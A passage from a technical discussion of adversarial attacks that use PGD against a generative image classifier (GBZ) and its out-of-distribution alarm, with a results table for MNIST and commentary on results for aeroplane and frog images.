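Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together, using PGD on a loss with a term for each. The table shows their results for GBZ on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2 and the detector that checks the joint probability of image and label. The last column, calculated here, is the share of all images that fooled both.

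| Weight on the alarm | Classifier accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 91% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 70% | 17% |
| 1 | 71% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 12% | 8% |

On MNIST, the alarm reduces the attacker's success rate from 64% to 22% when the attacker uses the best single weight for all images. An attacker could do better by choosing the weight separately for each image, or by using the stronger loss that Tramèr and colleagues later found for this classifier.

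Li and colleagues' results on aeroplanes and frogs don't support their conclusion that an attacker can't fool both the classifier and the alarm at once. With a budget of 0.1, classifier accuracy was about 60% for GBZ and 30% for a related model, and the alarm detected only about 6% and 1% of attacks, little or no better than the 5% false-alarm rate they had accepted on clean images. About 69% of images fooled both parts of the related model. The results hardly changed when they varied the alarm's weight from 0.1 to 10,000. They suspect that the attack kept finding the same region, to which the model wrongly gives a high density.
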